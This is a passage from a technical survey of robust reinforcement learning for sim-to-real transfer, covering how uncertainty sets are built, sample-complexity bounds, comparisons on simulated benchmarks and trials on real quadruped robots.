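The narrowest set leaves out the real floor, so a robot trained on it falls, while the widest set includes floors nearly as slippery as ice and makes the robot move very slowly. The upper limit on friction has no effect here, so measuring it more precisely would not help.

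A wide uncertainty set can also contain tasks that no policy could solve. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated robot arm to put a peg hanging from a rope into a hole in a box. When they varied the peg, rope and box over wide ranges, a large share of the tasks had no solution because the peg was too big or the rope too short.

A small omission from the training model can change which action is best. Li, Ren and colleagues give an example in *Policy Learning for Robust Markov Decision Process with a Mismatched Generative Model*, with two actions and a state that the training model never reaches. If the real transition probabilities can differ from the training ones by more than 0.02, the robust choice switches from one action to the other. Two robust learning methods that explored the training model step by step never visited the missing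 state in 20,000 interactions, so they could not account for it.

### Sources of a set

Engineering tolerances are the simplest source of ranges for Ω. If a supplier guarantees a motor's torque constant to within 5%, that range can be used directly. But tolerances describe new parts, and data sheets don't cover conditions at the deployment site, such as the friction of a customer's floor.

In system identification, an engineer sends commands to the robot, records its motion, and estimates the masses and friction coefficients by finding the values with which the simulator best reproduces the recording. A 95% confidence region also includes values that fit the recording less closely but well enough to pass a cut-off. The cut-off is chosen so that the region would contain the true values in 95% of repeated experiments.

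The best fit alone gives no such region, because a single fitted simulator carries no information about its own uncertainty, as Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles*. They build an ensemble by repeatedly drawing episodes from the dataset at random with replacement and refitting the simulator. They use the ensemble to compare learning algorithms by their average performance, but a designer could also take the range of the fitted values as Ω. This range shrinks to nothing as the dataset grows, so it reflects a shortage of data and does not measure flaws in the simulator's equations.

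A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior distribution, which expresses what the designer believed beforehand. The designer can then choose Ω to be the smallest region that holds 95% of the posterior distribution. A good prior makes this region much smaller when data are scarce, but a bad prior can make it exclude the true value.

For tables of transition probabilities, the usual choice is a ball around the observed frequencies p̄. *Beyond Confidence Regions* gives a standard radius for n recorded steps from each state and action:

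Σ |p(s′) − p̄(s′)| ≤ √( (2/n) log(SA·2^S/δ) )

With this radius, all the balls contain the true probabilities at once with probability at least 1 − δ, but the balls can be large. With 100 states, 5 actions, δ = 0.05 and 100 recorded steps per pair, the right-hand side is 1.25, so the adversary can move up to 63% of the probability. Reducing that to 10% takes about 3,900 steps per pair, or nearly two million in total. For a pair with no data, *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) puts every possible distribution into the set, so the adversary can send the agent to any state.

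Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* that many researchers pick a small radius by hand. Such a radius reflects how much caution the designer wants, but does not give a probability that the uncertainty set contains the real system.

### Joint coverage

If an engineer estimates ten parameters with independent errors and gives each a 95% interval, the resulting box has only about a 60% probability (0.95¹⁰) of containing the real system. The last column of the table assumes normally distributed errors.

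| Parameters | Joint coverage with 95% intervals | Level each interval needs for 95% joint coverage | Half-width in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 1.96 |
| 3 | 86% | 98.3% | 2.39 |
| 10 | 60% | 99.5% | 2.80 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 99.95% | 3.47 |

If the errors depend on one another, the engineer can divide the permitted 5% chance of a miss equally among the intervals. With ten intervals at 99.5% each, all ten simultaneously contain their true values at least 95% of the time, whatever the dependence.

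Each of the ten intervals then has to be 43% wider, which is a modest increase. The corners of the box are a bigger problem, because all ten parameters can take their worst values at once there. Suppose the return falls by one point for each standard error that any parameter moves in the bad direction. The worst case over the box is a loss of 28 points, compared with 13.5 points over an ellipsoid that has the same 95% coverage but excludes the corners. However, the ellipsoid lets a single parameter move further, up to 4.3 standard errors, so it is a poor choice if one parameter dominates the return.

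Known physical relations can remove implausible combinations too. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) uses the example of a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the probability that a command arrives is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the weights v₁ and v₂ are known and the channel reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are not. The usual method gives each position its own interval for this probability. Schnitzer and colleagues keep only the pairs (θ₁, θ₂) that satisfy all the intervals.

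Suppose the data put θ₁ and θ₂ each between 0.6 and 0.8, and their average between 0.72 and 0.78. At a position the rover has never visited, where the probability is 0.8θ₁ + 0.2θ₂, separate intervals would allow any value from 0 to 1. The shared parameters restrict it to between 0.67 and 0.79. The sets in the paper's experiments were also substantially tighter than separate intervals. However, sets built this way are not rectangular, so Schnitzer and colleagues enclose them in larger sets that are easier to solve. This keeps the guarantee but loses some of the tightness.

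Joint coverage is also more than the lower bound requires. A confidence region gives a guarantee for every policy and value function at once, although the designer will use only one policy. *Beyond Confidence Regions* uses this fact in a method called RSVF. For a given value function v, only the expected next value Σ p(s′)v(s′) matters, and only overestimating it is dangerous. For each state and action, RSVF draws possible transition probabilities from the posterior and finds a level that the expected next value exceeds with the required probability. The set then needs to contain some distribution whose expected next value is at or below this level, but it need not contain the true distribution. Since v itself depends on the sets, RSVF alternates between solving the robust problem and resizing them.

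In a test with one action and five next states, the target was a lower bound that fails 5% of the time. With both Bayesian and non-Bayesian confidence regions, the bound never failed in 200 simulated datasets, so the regions were larger than necessary. With RSVF, it failed about 5% of the time, as intended. On two full decision problems, RSVF again gave tighter bounds than confidence regions did, but its bounds never failed, so its sets were still too cautious.

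### Errors that no parameter expresses

Better intervals do not help if the simulator's equations have the wrong form. Suppose a real joint resists motion with a constant torque of 2 newton-metres, but the simulator models friction only as damping, a torque equal to b times the speed. An engineer who records the joint at 4 radians per second will estimate b = 0.5. With that value, the simulator predicts a quarter of the real resistance at 1 radian per second and twice the real resistance at 8. More recordings at 4 radians per second narrow the confidence interval around 0.5, even though that value is wrong at every other speed.

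Some of these errors come from the electronics. Aljalbout and colleagues describe manufacturers' motor controllers with hidden filters and current limits, power electronics that add hundreds of microseconds of delay, and safety routines that slow the robot down when messages go missing. A delay also breaks the model's assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, because earlier commands then affect it too.

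There are several partial remedies:

- The designer can add the missing quantity as a parameter, as the Saturn Lite team did with static friction. For a delay, the simulator also has to store recent commands as part of the state. This works only for effects that someone has noticed.
- The adversary can change an existing parameter at every step. In the joint example, b = 2/speed reproduces the real torque, so a time-varying b between 0.25 and 2 covers all speeds from 1 to 8 radians per second. It still cannot produce static friction, and it brings back the pessimism of the time-varying model.
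- The designer can train a network to predict the difference between the simulator and recordings of the real robot, and add its output to the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues list such residual models for the aerodynamics of fast quadrotors, for soft robot arms, and for unmodelled friction and flexibility. A residual model has little to go on in situations outside the recordings.
- Better hardware control can reduce the error itself. Fast low-level controllers, for example, correct many disturbances before they affect the policy.

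If the real system lies just outside Ω, a weaker guarantee still holds. Suppose that, for every state and action, the real transition probabilities are within a total-variation distance d of those of some model in Ω. If rewards are between 0 and 1, a bound in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) implies that the real return is at least the worst-case return minus d/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.001, the guaranteed return drops by 10, where the maximum possible return is 100. For a nearly deterministic robot, d is close to 1, so the bound is useless.

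### How many samples a robust policy needs

Suppose a learner can draw next states from the nominal model for any state and action, and wants a policy whose worst-case return is within ε of the best. For the ordinary problem without an adversary, the number of samples needed is, up to constants and logarithms,

SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

Shi and colleagues prove that a total-variation ball of radius ρ requires

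SA / ((1 − γ)² ε²) × min{ 1/(1 − γ), 1/ρ }

When ρ is below 1 − γ, the robust problem needs the same number of samples as the ordinary one. Above that, it needs fewer, by a factor of ρ/(1 − γ). The adversary can send the agent to the worst state with probability ρ at every step, which brings the values of different states closer together, so errors in the estimated probabilities matter less. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, the values of two states differ by at most about 9, compared with 100 in the ordinary problem.

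The result is different for a ball based on the chi-squared divergence, Σ (p(s′) − p₀(s′))²/p₀(s′). For a radius σ, Shi and colleagues prove that this number of samples is enough:

SA(1 + σ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

They also prove that no method can do better when the radius σ is about 1, so the robust problem then needs 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as the ordinary one. At much larger radii, the minimum number of samples keeps growing in proportion to σ.

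Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, obtained the tightest bounds so far for Kullback-Leibler balls. These bounds depend on p_min, the smallest non-zero probability in the nominal model. For a radius κ below 1, a sufficient number of samples is

SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) × [ 1 + min{ exp(κ/p_min), √κ/p_min } + √κ/(1 − γ) ]

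When κ is below both p_min and (1 − γ)², this again equals the ordinary number. For κ between 1 − γ and log(1/p_min), they prove that any method needs at least the ordinary number times the largest of 1, κe^κ/(1 − γ) and κ²(1 − γ)/p_min.

The table compares the balls for γ = 0.99, ignoring constants and logarithms. Equal radii do not mean equal caution in different balls.

| Ball | Radius | Samples relative to the ordinary problem |
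|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 or less | The same |
| Total variation | 0.1 | One tenth |
| Chi-squared | About 1 | 100 times |
| Kullback-Leibler, p_min = 0.001 | 0.05 | Between 5 and 250 times |

The last two balls require many samples because they let the adversary multiply the probability of a rare disaster. Within a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.05, the adversary can raise an outcome's probability from a nominal 0.1% to about 2.3%. The worst case then depends heavily on an event that occurs about once in a thousand draws.

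The problem becomes simple again for very large Kullback-Leibler balls. Once κ reaches log(1/p_min), the adversary can put all the probability on the worst next state that the nominal model allows. The learner then only has to find out which next states are possible, without estimating their probabilities. This takes about SA/p_min samples, regardless of the accuracy ε.

All these bounds assume sa-rectangular sets. Li and colleagues cover more general sets, including ones that link different states, as long as the allowed perturbations change smoothly with the nominal model. Their bound grows with S² instead of S, and their method needs a solver for the game between agent and adversary, which may take far too long for sets that link states.

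The number of samples matters little when the nominal model is a fast simulator. When the samples are records of patients or machines, needing 100 times as many can rule out a ball. A small sample requirement is still a poor reason to choose a ball, because it does not make the ball more likely to contain the real system.

### Improving the simulator with real data

Data from the real system can also correct the simulator while the policy is being developed. SimOpt, the method of Chebotar and colleagues, does this for domain randomisation. It starts with a normal distribution over the simulator's parameters and repeats four steps:

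1. Train a policy on settings drawn from the distribution.
2. Run the policy a few times on the real robot.
3. Run the same policy in the simulator at many settings, and measure how far the simulated observations are from the real ones.
4. Shift the distribution towards the settings with the smallest differences, but only by a limited amount.

SimOpt limits each update so that the new simulator settings stay close to those the policy trained on. It needs observations from the real robot, such as joint angles and the position of a peg, but no reward measurements. In a simulated drawer-opening task, starting with a moderately wide distribution of settings and updating it worked better than training on a very wide one. Policies trained with SimOpt also transferred to two real robot arms, one placing the peg and one opening a drawer. SimOpt maximises the average return and does not give a probability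 that the final distribution covers the real system.

SimOpt matches the trajectories of the current policy. A later policy may do well in simulation precisely because it exploits an error elsewhere. Dann and colleagues therefore choose the simulator M̂ that minimises the largest error in any policy's return:

min over M̂ of max over π of | J_M(π) − J_M̂(π) |

Here M is the real environment. If this largest error is at most g, every policy's real return is at least its simulated return minus g. This lower bound does not use Ω, but estimating g requires data from the real environment.

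Searching over all policies directly takes a lot of computation, so the method trains a critic to tell real next states from simulated ones. It then trains a separate policy whose reward is the simulator's error at each step, so that the policy learns to reach the situations the simulator predicts worst. The method collects new data there and retrains the simulator. Dann and colleagues prove that the largest error in return is at most a constant times the highest total prediction error that such a policy can accumulate. The approach is also useful when no available simulator is correct. For example, if a camera image includes a television showing static, this objective gives the static no weight because it does not affect the return, whereas ordinary fitting wastes effort on it.

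One experiment used five control tasks with initial data that contained few ground contacts, joint-limit collisions and similar events. In these sensitive regions, ordinary fitting produced prediction errors 1.55 to 2.2 times as large as the new method's. On the pendulum, the new method reduced error there from 0.178 to 0.081 but raised average error from 0.055 to 0.076. The new method had an advantage in this comparison because it could collect extra data where it was wrong, while the ordinary simulator had only the initial data.

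In a second, fairer experiment, each method collected a million steps of its own data, and the ordinary method used a reward-seeking policy to do so. The team then trained new policies entirely within each learned simulator. Policies trained in the new simulator came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while those trained in the ordinary simulator failed on three. In both experiments, the "real" environment was itself a physics simulator. On hardware, a policy that seeks out collisions and joint limits could damage the robot.

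*Sim2Act* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to supply chains. Its simulator learns from past orders to predict delays and delivery times, and a policy then learns from the simulator how to ship new orders. During the simulator's training, an adversary puts more weight on the states and actions with the largest prediction errors, and the simulator learns to reduce the weighted error. This is meant to keep small errors from changing which action looks best. But the weights depend only on the size of the errors, and the objective does not measure whether an error changes the ranking of the actions.

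Sim2Act trains the policy by perturbing each state in several ways and favouring actions that do better than the group's average. Cao and colleagues chose this over a worst-case objective to avoid policies that give up every risky but profitable action. The table compares Sim2Act with its predecessor, Sim2Dec. The decision score is the sum of the on-time rate and a normalised profit, with a maximum of 2.

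| Dataset | Simulator accuracy: Sim2Dec | Simulator accuracy: Sim2Act | Decision score: Sim2Dec | Decision score: Sim2Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataCo | 0.935 | 0.935 | 1.103 | 1.123 |
| GlobalStore | 0.959 | 0.965 | 1.272 | 1.291 |
| OAS | 0.626 | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.672 |

The gains without noise are small. With noise, Sim2Dec's score on DataCo fell to 1.034, while Sim2Act's stayed at 1.122. Adding only the new simulator training to Sim2Dec reduced the profit loss under noise from 6.9% to 4.8%, so part of the robustness comes from the simulator and part from the perturbed policy training. All the tests used historical records and artificial noise, and no company used the policy to ship goods.

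Fitting an uncertainty set or simulator to a particular decision can also invalidate its statistical coverage, because the same data are used to fit it and to check it. Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, solve this problem for robust optimisation in general. They use one dataset to learn the set's shape, choosing the one that minimises the robust decision's loss, and then adjust the set's size on a second, independent dataset to restore the required coverage.

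## Results on simulated benchmarks

In simulated benchmarks, the test environments are settings of the simulator that the policy trained in, so Ω contains them by construction. This avoids the hardest part of choosing Ω, which is making sure it includes the environments the policy will face. The benchmarks can therefore show whether max-min training raises the lowest return in Ω, and how much it lowers the average return.

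### Measuring the worst case

No formula gives the minimum return over a continuous range of masses and friction coefficients, so researchers estimate it with the grid test that Tanabe and colleagues used for M2TD3. They choose ten values for each parameter, run several episodes at every combination, and take the lowest mean return as the worst case.

The grid can overstate worst-case performance because it skips the values between its points. If friction runs from 0.1 to 4.0, as in some HalfCheetah tasks, neighbouring grid values are 0.43 apart. A policy that fell over only at frictions between 0.2 and 0.5 would stay upright at all ten grid values.

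Random variation between episodes instead tends to make the reported worst case too low, because the lowest of many noisy averages is usually low partly by chance. Suppose a policy has an expected return of 1,000 at every setting, and single episodes vary with a standard deviation of 100. The lowest of 1,000 averages will be about 940 with 30 episodes per setting, as in the M2TD3 tests, and about 855 with five, as in the later tests. A reported worst case can therefore err in either direction, and a policy with erratic returns looks worse than a steady one with the same expected returns.

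With ten values per parameter, a grid has 1,000 settings for three parameters and a million for six. At five episodes of up to 1,000 steps per setting, testing one policy on three parameters can take five million simulator steps, as many as training it does. Testing it on six could take five billion. Zouitine and colleagues note that the grid search they used to check IWOCS will not scale to more parameters. An evolutionary search such as CMA-ES can handle more parameters, but it can miss the worst setting.

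*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) focuses tests on likely failures, using an approximate model of the agent's probability of failure. The method draws a batch of random starting conditions, tests the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeats with a new batch until the agent fails. If a policy fails under one starting condition in 10,000, random testing needs about 10,000 episodes on average to find a failure, while testing guided by a good model needs far fewer. The new batches matter because the model's top prediction may be wrong.

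All of these estimates depend on ranges that benchmark designers set by hand. In the MuJoCo tasks, the Ant robot's torso mass runs from 0.1 to 3.0, with a default of 0.33. The masses of its two front legs run from 0.01 to 3.0, with defaults of 0.04 and 0.06. On a grid with ten equally spaced values for each mass, including both endpoints, the torso and both front legs are all heavier than the default in 729 of the 1,000 settings. Nine of the ten values for each leg are more than five times its default mass. The average return over this grid is therefore mostly an average over very heavy robots, and is a poor measure of how the robot performs at its default setting.

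### The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite

The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, which Zouitine and colleagues released in June 2024, packages these tests as software. It includes the six MuJoCo environments from the M2TD3 experiments, with one to three uncertain parameters each, and sets of bounded forces modelled on those in RARL. Users can change parameters, attach an adversary and generate the evaluation grid through one interface.

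For the published comparison, the team used the three-parameter sets of five environments, leaving out the pendulum. They compared ordinary TD3 trained at the default setting, domain randomisation, M2TD3, RARL and action-robust training, in which the adversary blends its own command into the agent's. They trained each method ten times, for five million steps per run. All five methods use TD3, which makes the comparison fairer to RARL than the 2022 comparison, in which RARL used the weaker DDPG.

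In the table, ordinary TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1 on every task. "DR" is domain randomisation and "AR" is action-robust training.

| Task | Worst case: DR | Worst case: RARL | Worst case: AR | Average: DR | Average: RARL | Average: AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.06 | 0.44 | −0.25 | 1.65 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.07 | 0.13 | −0.10 | 2.31 | −1.30 | −0.58 |
| Hopper | 0.86 | 0.50 | −0.31 | 2.08 | −0.99 | −0.85 |
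| HumanoidStandup | 0.04 | 0.44 | −2.22 | 1.15 | 0.47 | −0.83 |
| Walker | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.04 | 1.22 | −0.35 | −1.08 |
| Mean | 0.52 | 0.33 | −0.58 | 1.68 | −0.30 | −0.58 |

Averaged across the tasks, M2TD3 has the best worst-case return and domain randomisation has the best average return. RARL improves the worst case a little over ordinary training but lowers the average return on three of the five tasks. On HalfCheetah, its raw average return is 207, compared with 2,351 for ordinary TD3. Zouitine and colleagues cite RARL as an example of a robust method whose policies may have little practical use.

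The means do not show how widely scores vary between training runs, a problem that is greatest on HumanoidStandup. One unit of the normalised scale is M2TD3's lead over ordinary TD3, which on this task is about 7,300 points, while the standard deviation across M2TD3's runs is about 24,300. Small differences in skill or luck therefore produce large differences in normalised scores. Excluding this task raises action-robust training's mean worst-case score from −0.58 to −0.18 and domain randomisation's from 0.52 to 0.64.

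Going by the raw scores and their standard deviations over the ten runs, M2TD3's worst-case score is more than two standard errors above domain randomisation's only on Ant, where it is 2,323 against 20. On Walker it leads by 1.8 standard errors. The other three differences are smaller than one standard error, and domain randomisation is ahead on HalfCheetah. M2TD3's lead over ordinary training is much more reliable, at more than four standard errors on every task except HumanoidStandup.

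Zouitine and colleagues suggest that domain randomisation does well on HalfCheetah because the robot is naturally well balanced, so the worst settings matter less. But ordinary TD3 averages 2,351 on this task and scores −546 in the worst case, so a policy clearly does badly in some settings if it has never trained on them. Random sampling may cover those settings well enough that an explicit search for them adds nothing.

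The losses in average return are clearer than the gains in worst-case return. Domain randomisation's average is 34% higher than M2TD3's on Ant, 54% higher on HalfCheetah and 41% higher on Hopper, all well outside the variation between runs. The two methods are about equal on the other two tasks. M2TD3 still has a higher average than ordinary TD3 on all five, so Zouitine and colleagues' conclusion that it preserves average performance is true relative to a policy trained at a single setting. The suite's results do not include returns at the default setting, so they cannot show how much return a robust policy loses when the simulator is accurate.

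Both this comparison and the one from 2022 report worst cases for M2TD3 and domain randomisation with three uncertain parameters:

| Task | M2TD3, 2022 | M2TD3, suite | DR, 2022 | DR, suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 100 | 2,323 | −320 | 20 |
| HalfCheetah | 930 | 2,032 | 1,090 | 2,211 |
| Hopper | 284 | 274 | 210 | 245 |
| HumanoidStandup | 62,000 | 71,901 | 54,100 | 64,887 |
| Walker | 1,940 | 2,214 | 1,320 | 1,318 |

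The same method wins in both comparisons on each of the five tasks. M2TD3 wins on four, and this agreement makes its advantage there more believable than either set of runs would alone. The absolute scores agree much less well. M2TD3's score on Ant is 23 times as high in the suite as in the other comparison, although the suite uses the original M2TD3 code. The suite's smaller number of test episodes cannot explain its higher score, because extra noise lowers the minimum over the grid. Different versions of the simulated environments are one possible cause. The paper on time-constrained adversaries also reports worst-case scores at fixed settings, but these are the suite's own figures, so they do not count as a third comparison.

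Policies from action-robust training can still do poorly when masses and frictions change. The HalfCheetah policy earned 10,990 against its own adversary, but averaged 1,389 on the grid of masses and frictions, with a worst case of −819. The Hopper policy earned 3,140 against its adversary, but its worst case on the grid was about 6. The adversary changed only the motor commands, so the policies never trained with different masses or frictions.

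Other methods can exceed M2TD3's score of 1, as IWOCS did by a wide margin on Hopper. The ranking of methods depends on the adversary used in testing. Domain randomisation beat M2TD3 when Zouitine and colleagues let the parameters drift slowly.

The spread between training runs also matters to a designer. M2TD3's worst case on Walker averages 2,214 with a standard deviation of 1,330, so a single run could produce a very good policy or a poor one. Training several policies and keeping the best is sensible, but the designer should then test that policy on fresh episodes because of the optimizer's curse.

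### A wider range of disturbances

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extended testing to more than sixty tasks, including some with robot arms, dexterous hands and teams of agents. Its software can disturb the agent's observations, rewards or actions, or the environment itself. The disturbances can be random or adversarial and occur at every step or only occasionally.

The existing algorithms often did poorly. OMPO, which is designed for changing dynamics, lost much of its return when gravity and wind varied in Ant or the body's dimensions varied in Hopper. RSC, which looks for causal relations between features, performed better than two other robust methods on two robot-arm tasks where several features of the scene changed together. In another test, false observations chosen by a language model lowered the return of an ordinary PPO policy more than uniform random noise did.

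Gu and colleagues usually measure performance in the deployment environment, without taking a minimum over a set. None of the four robust algorithms they test trains against the worst mass or friction, so the results show how fragile current policies are but do not test max-min training.

### RobustRLlib: seventeen robust algorithms

The largest comparison so far is RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026. It covers 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones, some of which learn by interacting with a simulator and others from a fixed dataset. The robust ones include RARL, domain randomisation, robust fitted Q-iteration, the adversarial world models described earlier, and ATLA, which trains the policy against an adversary that distorts its observations. Two more algorithms also limit a safety cost.

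Chen and colleagues tested frozen policies under 273 perturbation configurations, such as "Hopper with gravity reduced by 20%". They used 220 for the main comparison and 44 to study individual kinds of disturbance in more detail, and the other nine include combinations of disturbances. For the main comparison, they trained each of 20 algorithms five times and ran 20 episodes per configuration. Scores run from 0 for a poor reference policy, usually a random one, to 100 for a good one, which puts results from different tasks on the same scale.

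The reported scores are averages over configurations, then over the quantities that were changed, then over tasks, so a policy can score well overall and still perform poorly in its worst configuration. The main comparison also changes only one quantity at a time, so it doesn't test combinations such as a heavy robot on a slippery floor.

RobustRLlib's table of methods does not include M2TD3. Several of the listed methods train against an adversary, but none searches a range of simulator parameters for the worst fixed value, so RobustRLlib does not show whether max-min training gives a better worst case than domain randomisation. Foffano and colleagues tested both M2TD3 and domain randomisation, but they used PPO for domain randomisation, while M2TD3 builds on TD3. Any difference in their results could therefore come from the underlying algorithm as well as the objective.

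### Smaller gains under larger shifts

The main comparison sorts perturbations into four levels by their distance from the default. On the walking and running tasks, the first level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the fourth changes them by 40%. Robust methods scored higher than standard ones at every level. Their average lead was 10.3 points at the first level and smallest, at 5.1 points, at the fourth, where a designer would need robustness most. Both groups also scored lower at the fourth level than at the first.

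Part of that lead comes from the standard algorithms that the robust methods extend. The next table separates the effect of those algorithms from the effect of the robust extensions. The first column of results compares each robust method with the standard algorithm it extends, and the second compares it with the average of all six standard algorithms. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Type of robust method | Gain over its own base algorithm | Gain over the standard average |
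|---|---|---|
| Simulator training, changed learning rule | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 |
| Simulator training, changed environment | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 |
| Fixed dataset, changed learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 |
| Fixed dataset, changed data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 |
| Fixed dataset, generative model | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 |

The generative methods have the largest gain over the standard average, but they all extend IQL, a strong algorithm for fixed datasets, and add only about 2.5 points to it. Methods that train in a simulator add more to their base algorithms. Chen and colleagues suggest that a fixed dataset may not cover the disturbed conditions, and that algorithms for such data are already cautious. The first column leaves out methods without a matching base algorithm, so some of its values come from a single method. The second row combines RARL with domain randomisation,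 so we cannot tell from its gain of 6.6 points whether an adversary works better than random draws.

### Domain randomisation and dynamics shifts

In the more detailed tests on Hopper, domain randomisation with soft actor-critic scored highest of the simulator-trained methods when the dynamics changed. Its training had varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10%, whereas most of the other methods had trained only at the default motor strength. This makes its lead less impressive, because three of the five dynamics tests changed motor strength. It did have to extrapolate, though, since the tests changed the strength by up to 20%.

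It also led when commands reached the motors late, although it was trained without delays. ATLA-SA, a version of ATLA with memory, was designed for disturbed observations and led under them, but it also led under disturbed actions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the kind of disturbance a method is meant to address does not reliably predict where it does best.

ATLA-SA had other advantages that may explain some of its success. It trained for about five million steps, compared with two million for ordinary PPO, and it could use the previous 100 steps to infer what had changed. Chen and colleagues kept the longer training because the original ATLA experiments used the same step counts. This makes the results comparable with the earlier ones but leaves the adversary's contribution unclear.

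*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared policies trained without randomisation to policies trained with four increasingly wide randomisation ranges. Narrow ranges often improved performance under changed dynamics, but widening them could undo some of the gain. The best width depended on the task and the learning algorithm.

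### Combined shifts

Real robots usually differ from their simulators in several ways at once. For the combined tests, Chen and colleagues took sets of disturbances from earlier robotics projects. The Hopper set changes friction, link masses and motor strength together, adds noise to the motor torques, delays commands by 8 or 16 milliseconds, and pushes the torso with a force of 119 newtons every 625 steps. A second set, for an arm that pushes an object, changes masses, damping, motor strength, sensor noise and control timing, and moves the goal by 25 centimetres.

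The team tested the two methods it considered strongest, ATLA-SA and RORL. RORL learns from fixed datasets and smooths the policy's response to small observation errors. Changed dynamics lowered scores the most on both tasks. Delays alone cut the score on Hopper by about two-thirds, because a late correction makes the robot fall. On the pushing task, moving the goal cut the score by about a quarter. With all the disturbances together, both methods fell below half their undisturbed scores and did worse than under any single kind. The test did not include domain randomisation, which had performed best under changed dynamics.

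The team also fine-tuned a model that turns camera images into motor commands. Its task was to insert a battery into a computer mouse with two simulated arms. The model kept 95% of its undisturbed performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33% under the strongest image blur. An uncertainty set made only of physical constants can therefore omit the disturbance that reduces performance most. The model had no robust training, so the result is not evidence for or against the methods in the library.

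### A simulated humanoid and a drawer

The last tests used simulations of a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Franka arm that opens a drawer. Chen and colleagues compared ordinary PPO, domain randomisation, ATLA and the two algorithms that limit a safety cost, RAMU and SPiDR. SPiDR combines domain randomisation with a penalty that applies when differently randomised simulators predict different next states. Each method had three training runs and the same amount of training experience per task.

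Several test conditions lay outside the randomised training ranges. The G1 was trained with friction between 0.2 and 1.1, link masses within 30% of the default, and delays of up to 60 milliseconds. The tests lowered friction to 0.1, raised link masses to 50% above the default, and extended the delay to 80 milliseconds. The walking score was the return over five such conditions. A separate safety score measured how often the robot stayed upright for 20 seconds with delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds. The two policies with the highest walking scores stayed upright in only about a quarter of these episodes.

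On the drawer task, domain randomisation and SPiDR both opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes. SPiDR kept its joints within the permitted safety cost in 84% of them, and domain randomisation never did. Domain randomisation was trained without this cost limit, so the difference mainly reflects what each method was trained to optimise. Max-min training on the same reward would not have imposed the limit either, however large its uncertainty set.

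## Results on physical robots and other real systems

Simulated benchmarks are built on the assumption that the test conditions belong to Ω, but nobody can be sure of this on hardware. Trials on real robots therefore test that assumption, though few compare robust training directly with its alternatives. In those that do, policies trained with some kind of adversary or worst-case penalty usually beat ordinary policies and sometimes beat domain randomisation, with little measured loss in normal conditions. None of the trials below trains a policy against the worst mass or friction coefficient in a fixed range, as M2TD3 does in simulation.

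### What a trial on one robot can measure

The gap between a policy's performance in simulation and in reality can be misleading on its own. A policy that keeps the robot standing still may have no gap because it earns the same low return in both. A useful trial therefore compares the policy's real-world return with that of another policy on the same robot.

A single robot also has one mass and stands on one floor at a time, so a trial measures the return at one point of Ω. In the friction example, policy A would beat policy B on a floor with medium friction, even though B has the best worst-case return. Testing the worst case on hardware requires several floors, loads or robots. Trials on varied terrain come closest to this.

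### A worst-case penalty on the Unitree A1

*Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) applies a method derived from the robust Bellman equation to a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. The method trains only in the nominal simulator and subtracts a penalty from the critic's target. It treats each recorded next state as the centre of a narrow Gaussian distribution and lets a notional adversary shift that centre, furthest in the directions to which the next state's value is most sensitive.

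Unlike the total-variation and Kullback-Leibler penalties described earlier, this one can represent the slightly different next state that a heavier robot would reach.

The team trained policies to stand and to walk in the Bullet simulator, with the mass set to 12 kg and no sensor delay. They estimated that the real robot's mass was between 10 and 14 kg, its motor strength within 20% of the default, and its sensor delay between 0 and 40 milliseconds. Domain randomisation trained on exactly those ranges, so it used information that the penalised policy's training did not. Each policy then ran 50 episodes of about 30 seconds on the robot. The team scored each policy by the tenth percentile of its returns, which suits a method meant to protect against bad outcomes.

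In simulation, the ordinary policy did nearly as well as possible at both standing and walking, but it failed at both on the robot. It never reached a standing position, and when told to walk it hardly moved its legs. The penalised policy stood as well as it had in simulation. When walking, it bent and moved all four legs and went faster than the ordinary policy, but still performed much worse than in simulation. Domain randomisation offered no clear advantage for standing but did better for walking.

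So the penalty was enough for the easy task, but the harder one benefited from training on the right range of conditions. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker suggest combining the penalty with such training, which might allow narrower ranges. They also found the ranges hard to choose. The policy did not learn even in simulation when the range for the joint controllers' gains was wide, and it did not transfer when the range was narrow.

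The trial gives little evidence of how much performance a policy loses by being robust. In their simulated experiments, the team raised the penalty until performance on the nominal model dropped, which keeps the drop small by design. The 50 episodes show how consistently a policy behaves, but not how much the result would vary between training runs.

### A selective adversary on a humanoid

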